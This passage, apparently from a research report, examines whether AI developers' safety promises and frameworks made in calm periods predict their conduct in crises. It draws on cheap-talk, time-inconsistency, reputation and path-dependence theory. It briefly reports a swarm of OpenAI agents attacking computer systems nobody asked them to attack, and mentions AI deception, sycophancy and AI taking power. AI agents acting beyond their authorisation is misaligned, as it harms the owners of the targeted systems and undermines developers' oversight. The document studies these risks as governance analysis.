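# Whether AI developers' conduct in calm periods predicts their conduct in a crisis

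## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers are the companies that build and train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023 the leading ones have made many promises about safety. They have hired safety researchers, written procedures for determining whether a new model is dangerous, and said what they would do if it were. Most of this happened while caution required relatively little sacrifice. People who study AI governance disagree about how well outsiders can use this record to predict what the same companies will do when caution requires more.

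Some plans for making AI safe depend on the answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as people intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Nobody has a reliable method for aligning systems smarter than their overseers, and the big developers plan to have AI help find one. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in safety work.

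In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the window in which this would have to happen. In this "sweet spot", models can already improve safety work radically but cannot yet take power from humanity, given the restraints around them. The plan is to reach that window, stay in it as long as possible, and put a great deal of AI labour into safety while it lasts. But a model good enough to do this is probably also good enough to speed up the building of its successor. Someone at the company has to decide which job to give it, while rivals face the same decision. One of Carlsmith's practical worries is that developers won't put enough into the safety work.

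The window may not be far off. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's own figure that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI-agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August. It also reported that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they already help AI development. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers devise training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

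So developers can already try the plan on a small scale, but they have not promised how much of their AI labour will go to it. Rob Wiblin, introducing his interview with Cotra, noted that none of the companies had committed to a fraction, and that competition at the critical time might prove irresistible. In December 2026 Eli Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still called the companies' plans for such research "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Without a committed figure, an outsider has to judge a developer by what it has done so far.

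### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one calls for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve such frameworks by December 2025. Twenty companies had agreed since May 2024 to publish one. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes most such risk management as still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to write parts of it into law. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework.

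The if-then commitment is the most relevant part of a framework here. It is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place or work will wait. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes one about AI self-improvement. If a model can fully automate AI research, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its highest standard, "Critical". The test for this capability is fairly exact: either the model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a jump like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and can sustain that pace for several months.

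The "then" part of the commitment is less strictly defined than the "if" part. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who judge when a halt can end are therefore the same people who stand to lose from it.

METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting deployment (releasing a model or putting it to use) in nine. All twelve explain how the company will update the policy. Some room for updating is sensible, since nobody in 2023 could have written good tests for the models of 2026. But it also lets a developer rewrite an if-then commitment before its condition is met. Such conditions are sometimes met. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to cross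 the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework attaches the same kind of halt to that threshold.

### Calm periods and crises

In this report, a calm period is a time when a developer can take a precaution without losing much money, speed or rank. A crisis is a time when taking the precaution would mean large losses of these, or when the danger it guards against becomes evident, or both. Both terms are relative to a particular precaution. A developer could be in a crisis over cybersecurity and in a calm period over biological weapons in the same week, so there is no single date when calm ends for every developer.

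The definition of a crisis includes two pressures that can occur separately. Competitive pressure is the harm a developer expects from falling behind its rivals if it slows down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a rough idea of its size in November 2026, when he called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage.

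Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, makes the general argument that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore recommends measures for the whole industry that it does not promise to take alone.

Evident danger usually pushes developers to slow down. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry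 to slow down, although it had happened at a rival company.

A forecast that a crisis is coming therefore doesn't settle whether developers will speed up or slow down. Prediction is harder when the same event creates pressure to do both. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold marks the point at which new risks might outpace the company's oversight. It is presumably also the point at which a developer that kept going would pull away from its rivals fastest. Anyone who fears AI in the wrong hands also has a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down at what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", but he rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

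### Statements, procedures, people and equipment

Early conduct also takes several forms. Some of it consists of statements about what a developer believes or intends, such as the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals on which it will grade itself, but "not hard commitments". Some consists of procedures the organisation repeats, such as testing models at fixed intervals, publishing risk reports, or running a channel through which staff can report breaches of the policy. Early conduct also includes maintaining people and equipment, such as alignment researchers, secured computing clusters and monitoring systems, which cost money continuously. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it expanded in 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers.

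A single policy can contain both promises that apply all the time and promises that apply only under certain conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* distinguishes two promises in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023. Anthropic said it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that it would appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company has to pay the officer, who has a job to do whether or not any model is dangerous, while the pledge to pause requires no sacrifice until the company would have to pause. Asking whether "safety commitments" last without separating the two kinds would obscure a difference that may matter a lot.

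Procedures are also easier to check. Anthropic (2026) admits, in its online log of changes to the policy, that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The extension might be sensible or the start of a gradual loosening, and a three-day delay is little evidence either way. But the lapse is visible only because the policy set a deadline, which statements of good intentions seldom do.

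### How early conduct could predict later conduct

A developer's conduct in a calm period could predict its conduct in a crisis in two ways. Early conduct may reveal a lasting trait of the developer, such as how much its leaders care about safety compared with winning. Or it may constrain the developer by changing the consequences of its later choices.

The essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* uses companies' current staffing to predict how they will use human-level AI. AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small share of them to alignment. If it will make sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, why doesn't it make sense to put most of the human researchers on it now? Companies will most likely divide their AI labour the way they divide their staff.

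The essay considers the objection that present models are not very dangerous, and that a company might change its priorities when they nearly are. It answers that a company which means to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now. Amodei gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current models can teach them a lot. If he is right, a developer's refusal to slow down in 2023 reveals little about what it will do in 2027. His argument is weaker for staffing than for pauses. There was alignment research to do in 2023, so the number of people a company hired to do it is still some evidence of how the company will act later.

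The constraining route needs no assumptions about anybody's character. Carlsmith suggests that early restraint could make later restraint easier, because people get practice at coordinating, start to build the infrastructure, and come to see certain policies as real options. Suppose a company hires a safety team purely for publicity. That reveals nothing good about its leaders, but the company still has the researchers and their tools when the crisis comes, and dismissing them would attract attention. If a chief executive instead cares deeply about safety but builds nothing, the company loses the benefit of that concern when the chief executive leaves.

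The two routes call for different evidence. To judge what conduct reveals about a company, we need to know what the company gave up at the time and whether an indifferent company would have done the same. What the conduct constrains depends on what the company would lose by undoing it today.

Early restraint could even predict less restraint later. Carlsmith considers the possibility that a developer, or a whole society, has only a limited amount of restraint, so that using it early leaves less for when it would do the most good, though he isn't convinced that this limit exists. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink while promising to stop at the last second, partly because racing builds momentum.

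### The level of care and the order of developers

It also matters whether the prediction is about the developers' order or their level of care. Suppose three developers devote 20%, 10% and 5% of their research effort to safety in a calm period, and 4%, 2% and 1% in a crisis. Their early conduct predicts their order perfectly but their level of care very badly. If all three instead devote 12% in the crisis, the average hardly changes, but knowing who used to be the most careful no longer helps to tell them apart.

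An engineer choosing an employer can learn a lot just from the order of companies from most to least careful. Whether alignment research gets done in time depends on the level of care, and if Anthropic is right that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development, it depends heavily on the level at the least careful company.

How large a share would be enough is a separate problem. According to one reply to the essay on human-level AI, a company that continues to spend 5% of its resources on alignment might still keep up, because the AI labour it buys grows more powerful along with everything else. According to the same reply, this depends on how hard alignment is compared with making models more capable, and the chance of success probably keeps rising with the share a company spends. Knowing that a company's share is steady or modest therefore isn't enough to establish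 whether its care is adequate.

There are three competing views on how well AI developers' early conduct predicts their conduct in a crisis. The first is that early promises are cheap talk, statements that carry no penalty and don't limit what the speaker can do later. On this view, developers will drop their promises once the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. The second view is that early teams and procedures persist through path dependence, because each early choice makes it harder to change course later. The third is that what a developer does in a crisis depends far more on the rivals and dangers it faces at the time than on anything it said or built beforehand.

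## The view that early promises are cheap talk

In its strongest form, this view holds that even a sincere promise to pause may give outsiders very little evidence of what the company will do. The company will decide again when the time comes to pause. By then it will already have received the benefits of promising, and only the drawbacks of keeping the promise will remain. Economists have studied the two halves of this argument separately, as cheap talk and as time inconsistency.

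### When costless statements inform

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, because listeners act on it and the speaker cares what they do. In the paper's example, a firm wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, a demanding one that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, the firm can ask her how able she is, since a lie would hurt her too. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able, and the firm will learn nothing from her answer.

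AI developers sometimes benefit from telling the truth. A company that warns a government about a hacking group trying to steal its models wants the government to have accurate information, because a false report would send help to the wrong place. A claim to be careful is different, because careful and careless developers both benefit when customers, recruits and regulators think they are careful.

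Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. If the speaker and listener want the same thing, talk can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk is only "babbling", the economists' word for messages unrelated to the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between. In its model, the speaker knows some quantity exactly but ends up reporting only which of several ranges it falls in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the better the listener does in the most informative outcome.

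An invented example shows how vague statements can be informative even when exact ones can't be trusted. Suppose a developer's carefulness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each developer wants outsiders to think it is 10 points more careful than it is. Nobody could trust exact figures, because every developer would inflate them. But outsiders could still learn from two rough messages, "below 30" and "above 30", which would lead them to guess 15 and 65. A developer at exactly 30 wants them to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Developers below 30 prefer the lower message and developers above 30 prefer the higher one, so both messages are honest. If developers want to seem 25 or more points more careful than they are, however, no dividing line works and outsiders learn nothing from the messages.

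This result depends on a limit to how much anyone wants to exaggerate. Sally has such a limit when a higher claim brings a harder job that she would then have to do. A developer has one if outsiders will hold it to the standard it claims. If it can quietly lower the standard later, it has much less reason to be modest at the start.

By the same reasoning, unwelcome statements are more believable than reassuring ones. Early in 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. The announcement lost it goodwill among people worried about AI, and a company that firmly intended to pause alone would have had little reason to make it. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some investors presumably liked the news.

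### Promises about one's own conduct

A promise differs from a report about the present because the speaker can still decide whether to make it true. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether to believe a promise. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If a friend who wants to have dinner with you says "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", the statement passes both tests.

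A promise of restraint between rivals can fail because each gains by breaking it. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners each choose how hard to work on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard changes nothing even if the other partner believes it.

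Talk is more likely to help in a stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both catch rabbits. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 8. Each hunter wants to keep a promise to hunt the stag if the other will too. The promise still isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 by persuading the other to go after the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that listeners should ignore the promise. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would help a good deal in practice. They also note that people lie less than the theory implies, and that in experiments with moderate stakes many people play even the prisoner's dilemma as if they wanted to cooperate with a partner who cooperates.

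The argument therefore depends partly on whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the arguments that followed Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge. It quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as promising that if all its competitors transparently did the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better. A developer in a stag hunt would make that promise. But a developer that would use everyone else's pause to overtake them is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one such developer near the front could be enough to make the others stop cooperating.

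### How a sincere plan comes apart

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who make the best possible plan for their future spending will later stick to it if everything turns out as they expected. He found that they generally won't, because people give things more weight as those things get closer. People stick to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that 1957 matters as much relative to 1958 when 1957 arrives as it did in 1956.

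Suppose a company gives full weight to this year's costs and benefits, half weight to next year's and 45% to those of the year after. A pause next year would cost it 10 and bring a benefit of 15 a year later. Today, the cost counts as 5 and the benefit as 6.75, so the company plans to pause. When next year comes, the cost counts as 10 and the benefit as 7.5, so the company drops the plan even though it has learned nothing new.

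Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a planner can also have reason to abandon a plan when its priorities never change. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. Nobody would build there if they believed the government would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build and the government pays. Patents have the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

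A company's promise to pause resembles a government's promise of a patent, because both bring most of their benefits before they have to be kept. Recruits join, officials hold back from regulating and worried investors put in money because they expect the company to keep its word. When the company makes the promise, it can consider how its later decision will affect what these people do. By the time a pause falls due, they have already acted, so their response no longer gives the company a reason to pause.

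Time inconsistency differs from lying because a time-inconsistent company can sincerely promise to pause and, three years later, just as sincerely decide against it, whereas a liar knows the statement is false while making it. Kydland and Prescott deny that the policymakers in their account have to be "stupid or evil". Good evidence that a developer's leaders are honest therefore doesn't settle whether they will honor a promise that is hard to keep.

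Time inconsistency is also different from learning that a plan was mistaken. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces that the company had misjudged how promising the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. If that is the whole explanation, Anthropic's change of course wasn't time inconsistency in Strotz's sense, since his planners break their plans even when their forecasts prove right. The critics reply that the company should have foreseen the problem. Ruben Bloom says he predicted years earlier that competition would erode such commitments, and the journalist Garrison Lovely called it "extremely foreseeable" that Anthropic would be unable to keep its promises. This disagreement affects how much weight the next promise deserves, because a predictable reversal is a reason to discount any promise with the same incentives behind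 it, while an unlucky forecast is a reason to examine the next forecast closely.

### A promise to pause, in numbers

Suppose a developer promises to pause if its models become too dangerous. If people believe the promise, the developer gains goodwill worth 30 units. There is a 0.3 chance that its models will become that dangerous. Pausing would then lose the developer 60 units, while breaking the promise would lose it 20 through bad publicity, resignations and lost trust.

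| What happens | Goodwill | Expected later cost | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the developer keeps it | 30 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 12 |
| People believe the promise and the developer breaks it | 30 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 24 |
| Nobody believes the promise and the developer breaks it | 0 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | −6 |
| The developer promises nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the developer makes the promise, it can honestly reason that keeping its word is worth 12, which is better than promising nothing. But if the dangerous model arrives, the developer will lose 60 by keeping the promise and only 20 by breaking it, so it breaks it. The 0.3 probability and the 30 in goodwill no longer affect the choice, because the event has happened and the developer already has the goodwill. Informed observers can do this calculation in advance, so they discount the promise and the developer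 never gets the 30.

The developer gets 24 with naive observers, twice what it would get by keeping its word. Real audiences are probably mixed. If goodwill is proportional to the share of people who believe the promise, and the penalty for breaking it is still 20, the developer gains from a promise it will break once more than a fifth of people believe it. At three fifths, the promise is worth 12, as much as one that everyone believes and the developer keeps. A company can therefore benefit from promises that most well-informed people dismiss.

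If the penalty for breaking the promise were more than 60, the developer would keep it, observers would know that, and the promise would be worth 12. The developer would never incur the larger penalty. Being free to break its word therefore leaves a developer worse off when observers are informed, so it might want to give up some of that freedom.

The promise in this example isn't quite cheap talk, because breaking it carries a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats costless talk and verifiable disclosure as "two extremes in a continuum", and most developers' promises lie somewhere between them. How dependable a promise is depends largely on how the penalty for breaking it compares with the cost of keeping it when the developer has to decide. A penalty of 20 makes a promised precaution quite dependable if the precaution costs 10, but does little if it costs 60.

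### Why critics think AI developers' promises fail this test

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Precautions become more expensive as models become more capable.
2. The company that wrote a safety policy can rewrite it.
3. Outsiders cannot punish a broken promise in time to affect the decision.

If all three are true, keeping a promise will eventually hurt the company more than breaking it would, and the company will be free to break it.

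Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, says that whenever one has promised to do something safe and costly later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he allows is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind in order to sell it to Google with an ethics board, though Yudkowsky says Google then broke its promises about the board. Yudkowsky is relying on what he can recall, not a systematic count, and people tend to remember broken promises better than kept ones.

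The argument also requires that what a company loses by keeping a promise grow faster than what it loses by breaking it. A larger company has more customers, staff and officials to disappoint, so both losses may grow together. The premise is most convincing for promises to pause, because the revenue and the lead that a company would give up grow with its models. It is less convincing for safeguards such as misuse filters, which engineers may learn to run more cheaply.

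It is easier to show that developers can rewrite their promises, and this power caused most of the anger in 2026. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy "binds them to a mast". They were alluding to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz begins his paper with the same story, quoting the instruction to tighten the ropes if Odysseus begs for release. Anthropic had nobody with orders to refuse if it wanted to be released from its policy. The policy always allowed the company to revise it, as Habryka acknowledges. He complains that people who warned about this at the time were dismissed and insulted.

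One exchange in Mowshowitz's post shows how both sides could think they were right. A critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read them. He later explained that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. But an outsider who wanted to know whether Anthropic would pause also needed to know that the lines could move. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, which Hubinger had thought a substantial possibility. By April 2026 the market stood at about 0%.

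Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He says the early versions of the policy never settled what a "commitment" was in a document that everyone expected to change, and that they contained "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". In his account, the company never secretly decided that its commitments were soft. He thinks he and his colleagues showed poor judgement in presenting the policy as more ironclad than it was, but he maintains that Anthropic follows whichever version of its policies is currently published. If so, a safety framework is decent evidence of a company's current conduct, even if it is poor evidence of what the company will do after the next revision.

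The third premise concerns enforcement. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. Accountability, in Rost's test, requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, and that some competent body can make it justify itself and can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices that use AI, since it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. No outside body can withdraw a developer's permission to train a model because it broke a voluntary promise. Rost stresses that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but few people would dispute this difference in consequences.

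According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's commitments were enforced by the prospect that people would be angry if it broke them. That anger can come too late for someone who took a job at a company because of its promises, since they can resign but can't take back the years of work. There may also be no obvious moment to get angry. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

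Outsiders can also punish the wrong company. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety. In the worked example, only a developer that has made a promise can lose the 20. If outsiders punish developers for breaking promises but not for failing to make them, a developer is safest promising nothing.

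Not all the critics think companies should keep bad promises. Habryka thinks Anthropic's original policy was unworkable and the company was right to drop it, but should still be held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach. He summarizes the new policy as "no commitments, only statements of intent", and wants Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "committed".

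Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy at Anthropic, makes the opposite case, that companies know too little to choose binding promises wisely. Strotz similarly argued that people seldom bind themselves because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they give something up to keep their options open. Mowshowitz objects that anyone who wants to avoid binding promises can say the same. I think Karnofsky's argument gives a company a good reason not to bind itself, but the stronger the argument is, the less outsiders should rely on anything the company has promised.

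### Reputation and the last round

The main objection to this argument is that developers make promises repeatedly. They deal with the same customers, employees and governments year after year, and a company that breaks its word will find it harder to convince them of its next promise. The one-off penalty of 20 doesn't include this later loss of trust.

Suppose the developer in the worked example makes the same promise every year, each promise is worth 12 as long as people believe it, and one breach destroys that belief for good. Breaking the promise when a pause falls due saves 40 immediately (60 minus 20) but loses 12 in every later year. The developer will keep its word if it expects at least three and a third more years of the same business. That condition is easy for an ordinary company to meet, which explains why many businesses honour promises that no court would enforce.

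If two companies know they will deal with each other exactly twenty times, neither has a reputation to protect in the twentieth round, so both will cheat. Knowing that, they gain nothing from behaving well in the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, points out that this reasoning requires a final round. Without one, lasting cooperation can be rational, and few economies have a known end date.

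Reputation can still matter when everyone knows when the interaction will end. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) models an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors, who think there is a small chance that it likes fighting them. That chance is enough to make a firm that doesn't like fighting fight anyway, to keep competitors unsure. A developer could likewise keep its early promises so that people go on thinking it might be the kind of company that always does.

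Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the reputation holds until a fixed number of rounds before the end, no matter how many rounds of good behaviour came earlier. That number is log μ / log π, where μ is the initial chance that the firm is the tough kind and π is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the payoffs. If π is one half, reputation becomes unreliable in roughly the last three rounds when μ is one in ten, and in roughly the last seven when μ is one in a hundred.

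This makes it hard to predict a developer's conduct in a crisis from its conduct in calm periods. In the early rounds, a developer that would keep its word under any circumstances behaves the same way as one that is only protecting its reputation. A long record of kept promises shows that a developer has valued its reputation so far, but not which kind of developer it is, because the two kinds behave differently only near the end.

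People disagree about how close AI development comes to having a last round. A developer that expects automated research to put it permanently ahead of its rivals may think it will soon no longer need anyone's trust. One that expects a long contest, with several companies close together and governments still able to punish it, has strong reason to protect its reputation. A developer's incentive to keep its promises depends on which outcome it expects, even if it is wrong.

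Reputation should work fairly well to hold companies to promises that come up often, that outsiders can check and that are only moderately hard to keep, such as publishing test results on schedule. It should also work in many crises, because a company that discovers a dangerous hacking ability in its newest model will probably still be selling models next year. The cheap-talk view is strongest for a promise that a company might have to keep only once, at a great loss to itself, when it believes the outcome will decide who leads permanently. A promise to halt when AI can automate AI research is close to this case.

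Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for standing its ground in a confrontation with the US Department of War. He has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. A stand taken now at least shows what the company was willing to give up on that occasion.

Weak promises can still matter when a decision is close. The figure of 60 for pausing assumes that going ahead carries no danger to the developer itself. Suppose the developer believes there is a 10% chance that going ahead will cause a disaster in which it loses 500, an expected loss of 50. If it had promised nothing, it would go ahead, since 50 is less than 60. Breaking a promise would add 20, raising the expected loss to 70, so a developer that had promised to pause would do so.

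## The view that early teams and procedures persist

Most of what a company does in an ordinary week involves no new decision. Engineers run the tests they ran on the last model, monitoring software flags the same kinds of behaviour as before, and managers assign work to existing teams. A crisis leaves even less time than usual to redesign these routines. People who hold the strongest form of this view expect a developer to enter a crisis with roughly the precautions it has already built and mostly keep using them, regardless of its leaders' promises or motives. They can still accept the whole argument about promises, including that leaders may decide afresh whether to pause when a pause falls due.

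If early teams and procedures do persist, outsiders should spend less time reading pledges and more time counting researchers and examining tools and habits. But companies often drop projects, so people who hold this view need to explain why some early choices become hard to undo. Research on organisations offers several explanations.

### How early choices become hard to reverse

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur modelled path dependence as a competition between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. The same process can occur inside a company. Suppose a developer's teams choose, one at a time and in random order, between two testing systems, A and B. Half the teams get 5 more units of value from A, and the other half get 5 more from B. Each team already using a system adds 1 unit to its value for the next team, because teams can share tools and results. At first,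 every team picks the system that suits it. But once A has six more users than B, even the teams that B suits get more value from A, so every later team chooses A.

Systems A and B start with equal chances of winning. If A happens to get three users ahead, its chance rises to three in four, although neither system has improved. Once A is 20 users ahead, teams would keep choosing it even if engineers made B 10 units better for everyone.

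Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, divide this process into three phases. At first an organisation has many options, although its history already limits which ones its members consider. Then a decision, small or large, sets off a self-reinforcing process, and the options narrow. In the last phase the organisation is locked in, and its members repeat the same pattern even when another would work better.

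They name four mechanisms that can drive the middle phase, and all four could help entrench a safety test that a developer runs before each release. Shared rules save more effort as more people follow them, so release managers gain by planning their schedules around the test. Practices can complement each other, as when engineers build tools that use the test's results. People get better at what they repeat, so the testers become faster. People also tend to adopt what they expect others to adopt, so new recruits take for granted that every model goes through the test.

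Much of what people call path dependence does not meet this definition. The political scientist Paul Pierson raised the possibility that practices persist simply because they fit together. Sydow and colleagues reply that a good fit can make switching difficult, but that only a self-reinforcing process makes it steadily more difficult. They also say that past spending alone is not path dependence. A safety team that has spent three years producing papers nobody else at the company uses may be no harder to close than it was on its first day. To judge whether the team will last, an outsider could ask how many other people would have to change how they work if it disappeared.

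### Founders, core features and routines

Founders can also have lasting effects without any self-reinforcing process. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they were founded. In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik described this "imprinting" more precisely as a process in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change. The optics firm Carl Zeiss, for example, kept some ways of working from its founder and his partner, even though it lost staff and written knowledge in the Second World War and had to rebuild in very different conditions.

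An imprint is there from the beginning, whereas nobody can tell at the start of a path-dependent process which pattern will persist. If imprinting is the stronger force, we should predict an AI developer's conduct from how it worked when it had fifty employees. If path dependence is stronger, a developer that began carelessly could still become attached to a precaution it adopted later.

Some features of an organisation are also harder to change than others. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) recounts a ranking that Michael Hannan and John Freeman made in 1984. They ranked an organisation's mission as the hardest to change, followed by its form of authority, its core technology (including its employees' skills) and its marketing strategy. Their example was a university, which constantly replaces textbooks but would find it extraordinarily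 hard to turn a liberal arts curriculum into vocational training. They called this resistance structural inertia and thought it was partly a product of success, because customers and employees prefer organisations that behave reliably and can account for what they do.

Whether inertia protects a developer's safety work depends on whether that work is part of how the company exercises authority. Testing is part of it if the company can't release a model without the testing team's signature. If the team only advises the people who decide, its work is more peripheral and easier to change.

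The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the best-known account of routines in 1982. They argued that an organisation remembers how to do things largely by doing them, so it loses skills that its members stop practising. A routine can also serve as a truce. Suppose the testers at a developer want six weeks with each new model, the product managers want to allow only one week, and after a long quarrel they settle on three. Anyone who later proposes two weeks reopens the quarrel, and many people would rather put up with a schedule they dislike.

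This reasoning supports relying on precautions that people carry out regularly. It gives much less support to relying on a promise to halt development, because a company that has never halted has no practice at it. Nobody there has learned which jobs to stop first or what to tell customers, and the people who would lose from a halt have never had to agree to one.

### What happened to founders' models in Silicon Valley

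The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tested some of these ideas on young technology firms. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) used data on 100 firms to trace how founders' ideas about employment shaped the way the firms later managed staff. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied what happened when firms abandoned their founders' ideas.

By then the study covered 173 Silicon Valley firms in fields such as software, computer hardware, semiconductors and biotechnology. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was six years old when the researchers first visited in 1994 or 1995. They asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had begun with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. Two researchers separately classified the answers by what was meant to keep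 employees at the firm, how the firm chose them, and how it controlled their work. The categories allowed 36 combinations, but about 70% of founders described one of five models or something close to one.

| Model | What keeps employees | How the firm chooses them | How it controls work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for a particular task | Colleagues and culture |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
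| Commitment | A family-like bond | Fit with the company | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for a particular role | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for a particular task | Direct supervision |

Founders' models often lasted. In 44% of the firms with the necessary data, the chief executive's model matched the founder's on all three points. The rest had changed something within a few years, and change was much more common under a new leader. The models matched in 57% of the firms where a founder was still in charge and 23% of those where somebody else was.

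Firms that changed their model lost more staff. Baron and colleagues' estimates imply a yearly turnover of about 7% for a firm that had changed nothing and 21% for one that had changed its model on all three points. If those rates continued for four years, the first firm would keep about three quarters of its original employees and the second about two fifths. The departures seem to have been concentrated among long-serving staff. In the 54 firms with complete data, revenue tended to grow more slowly where turnover was higher.

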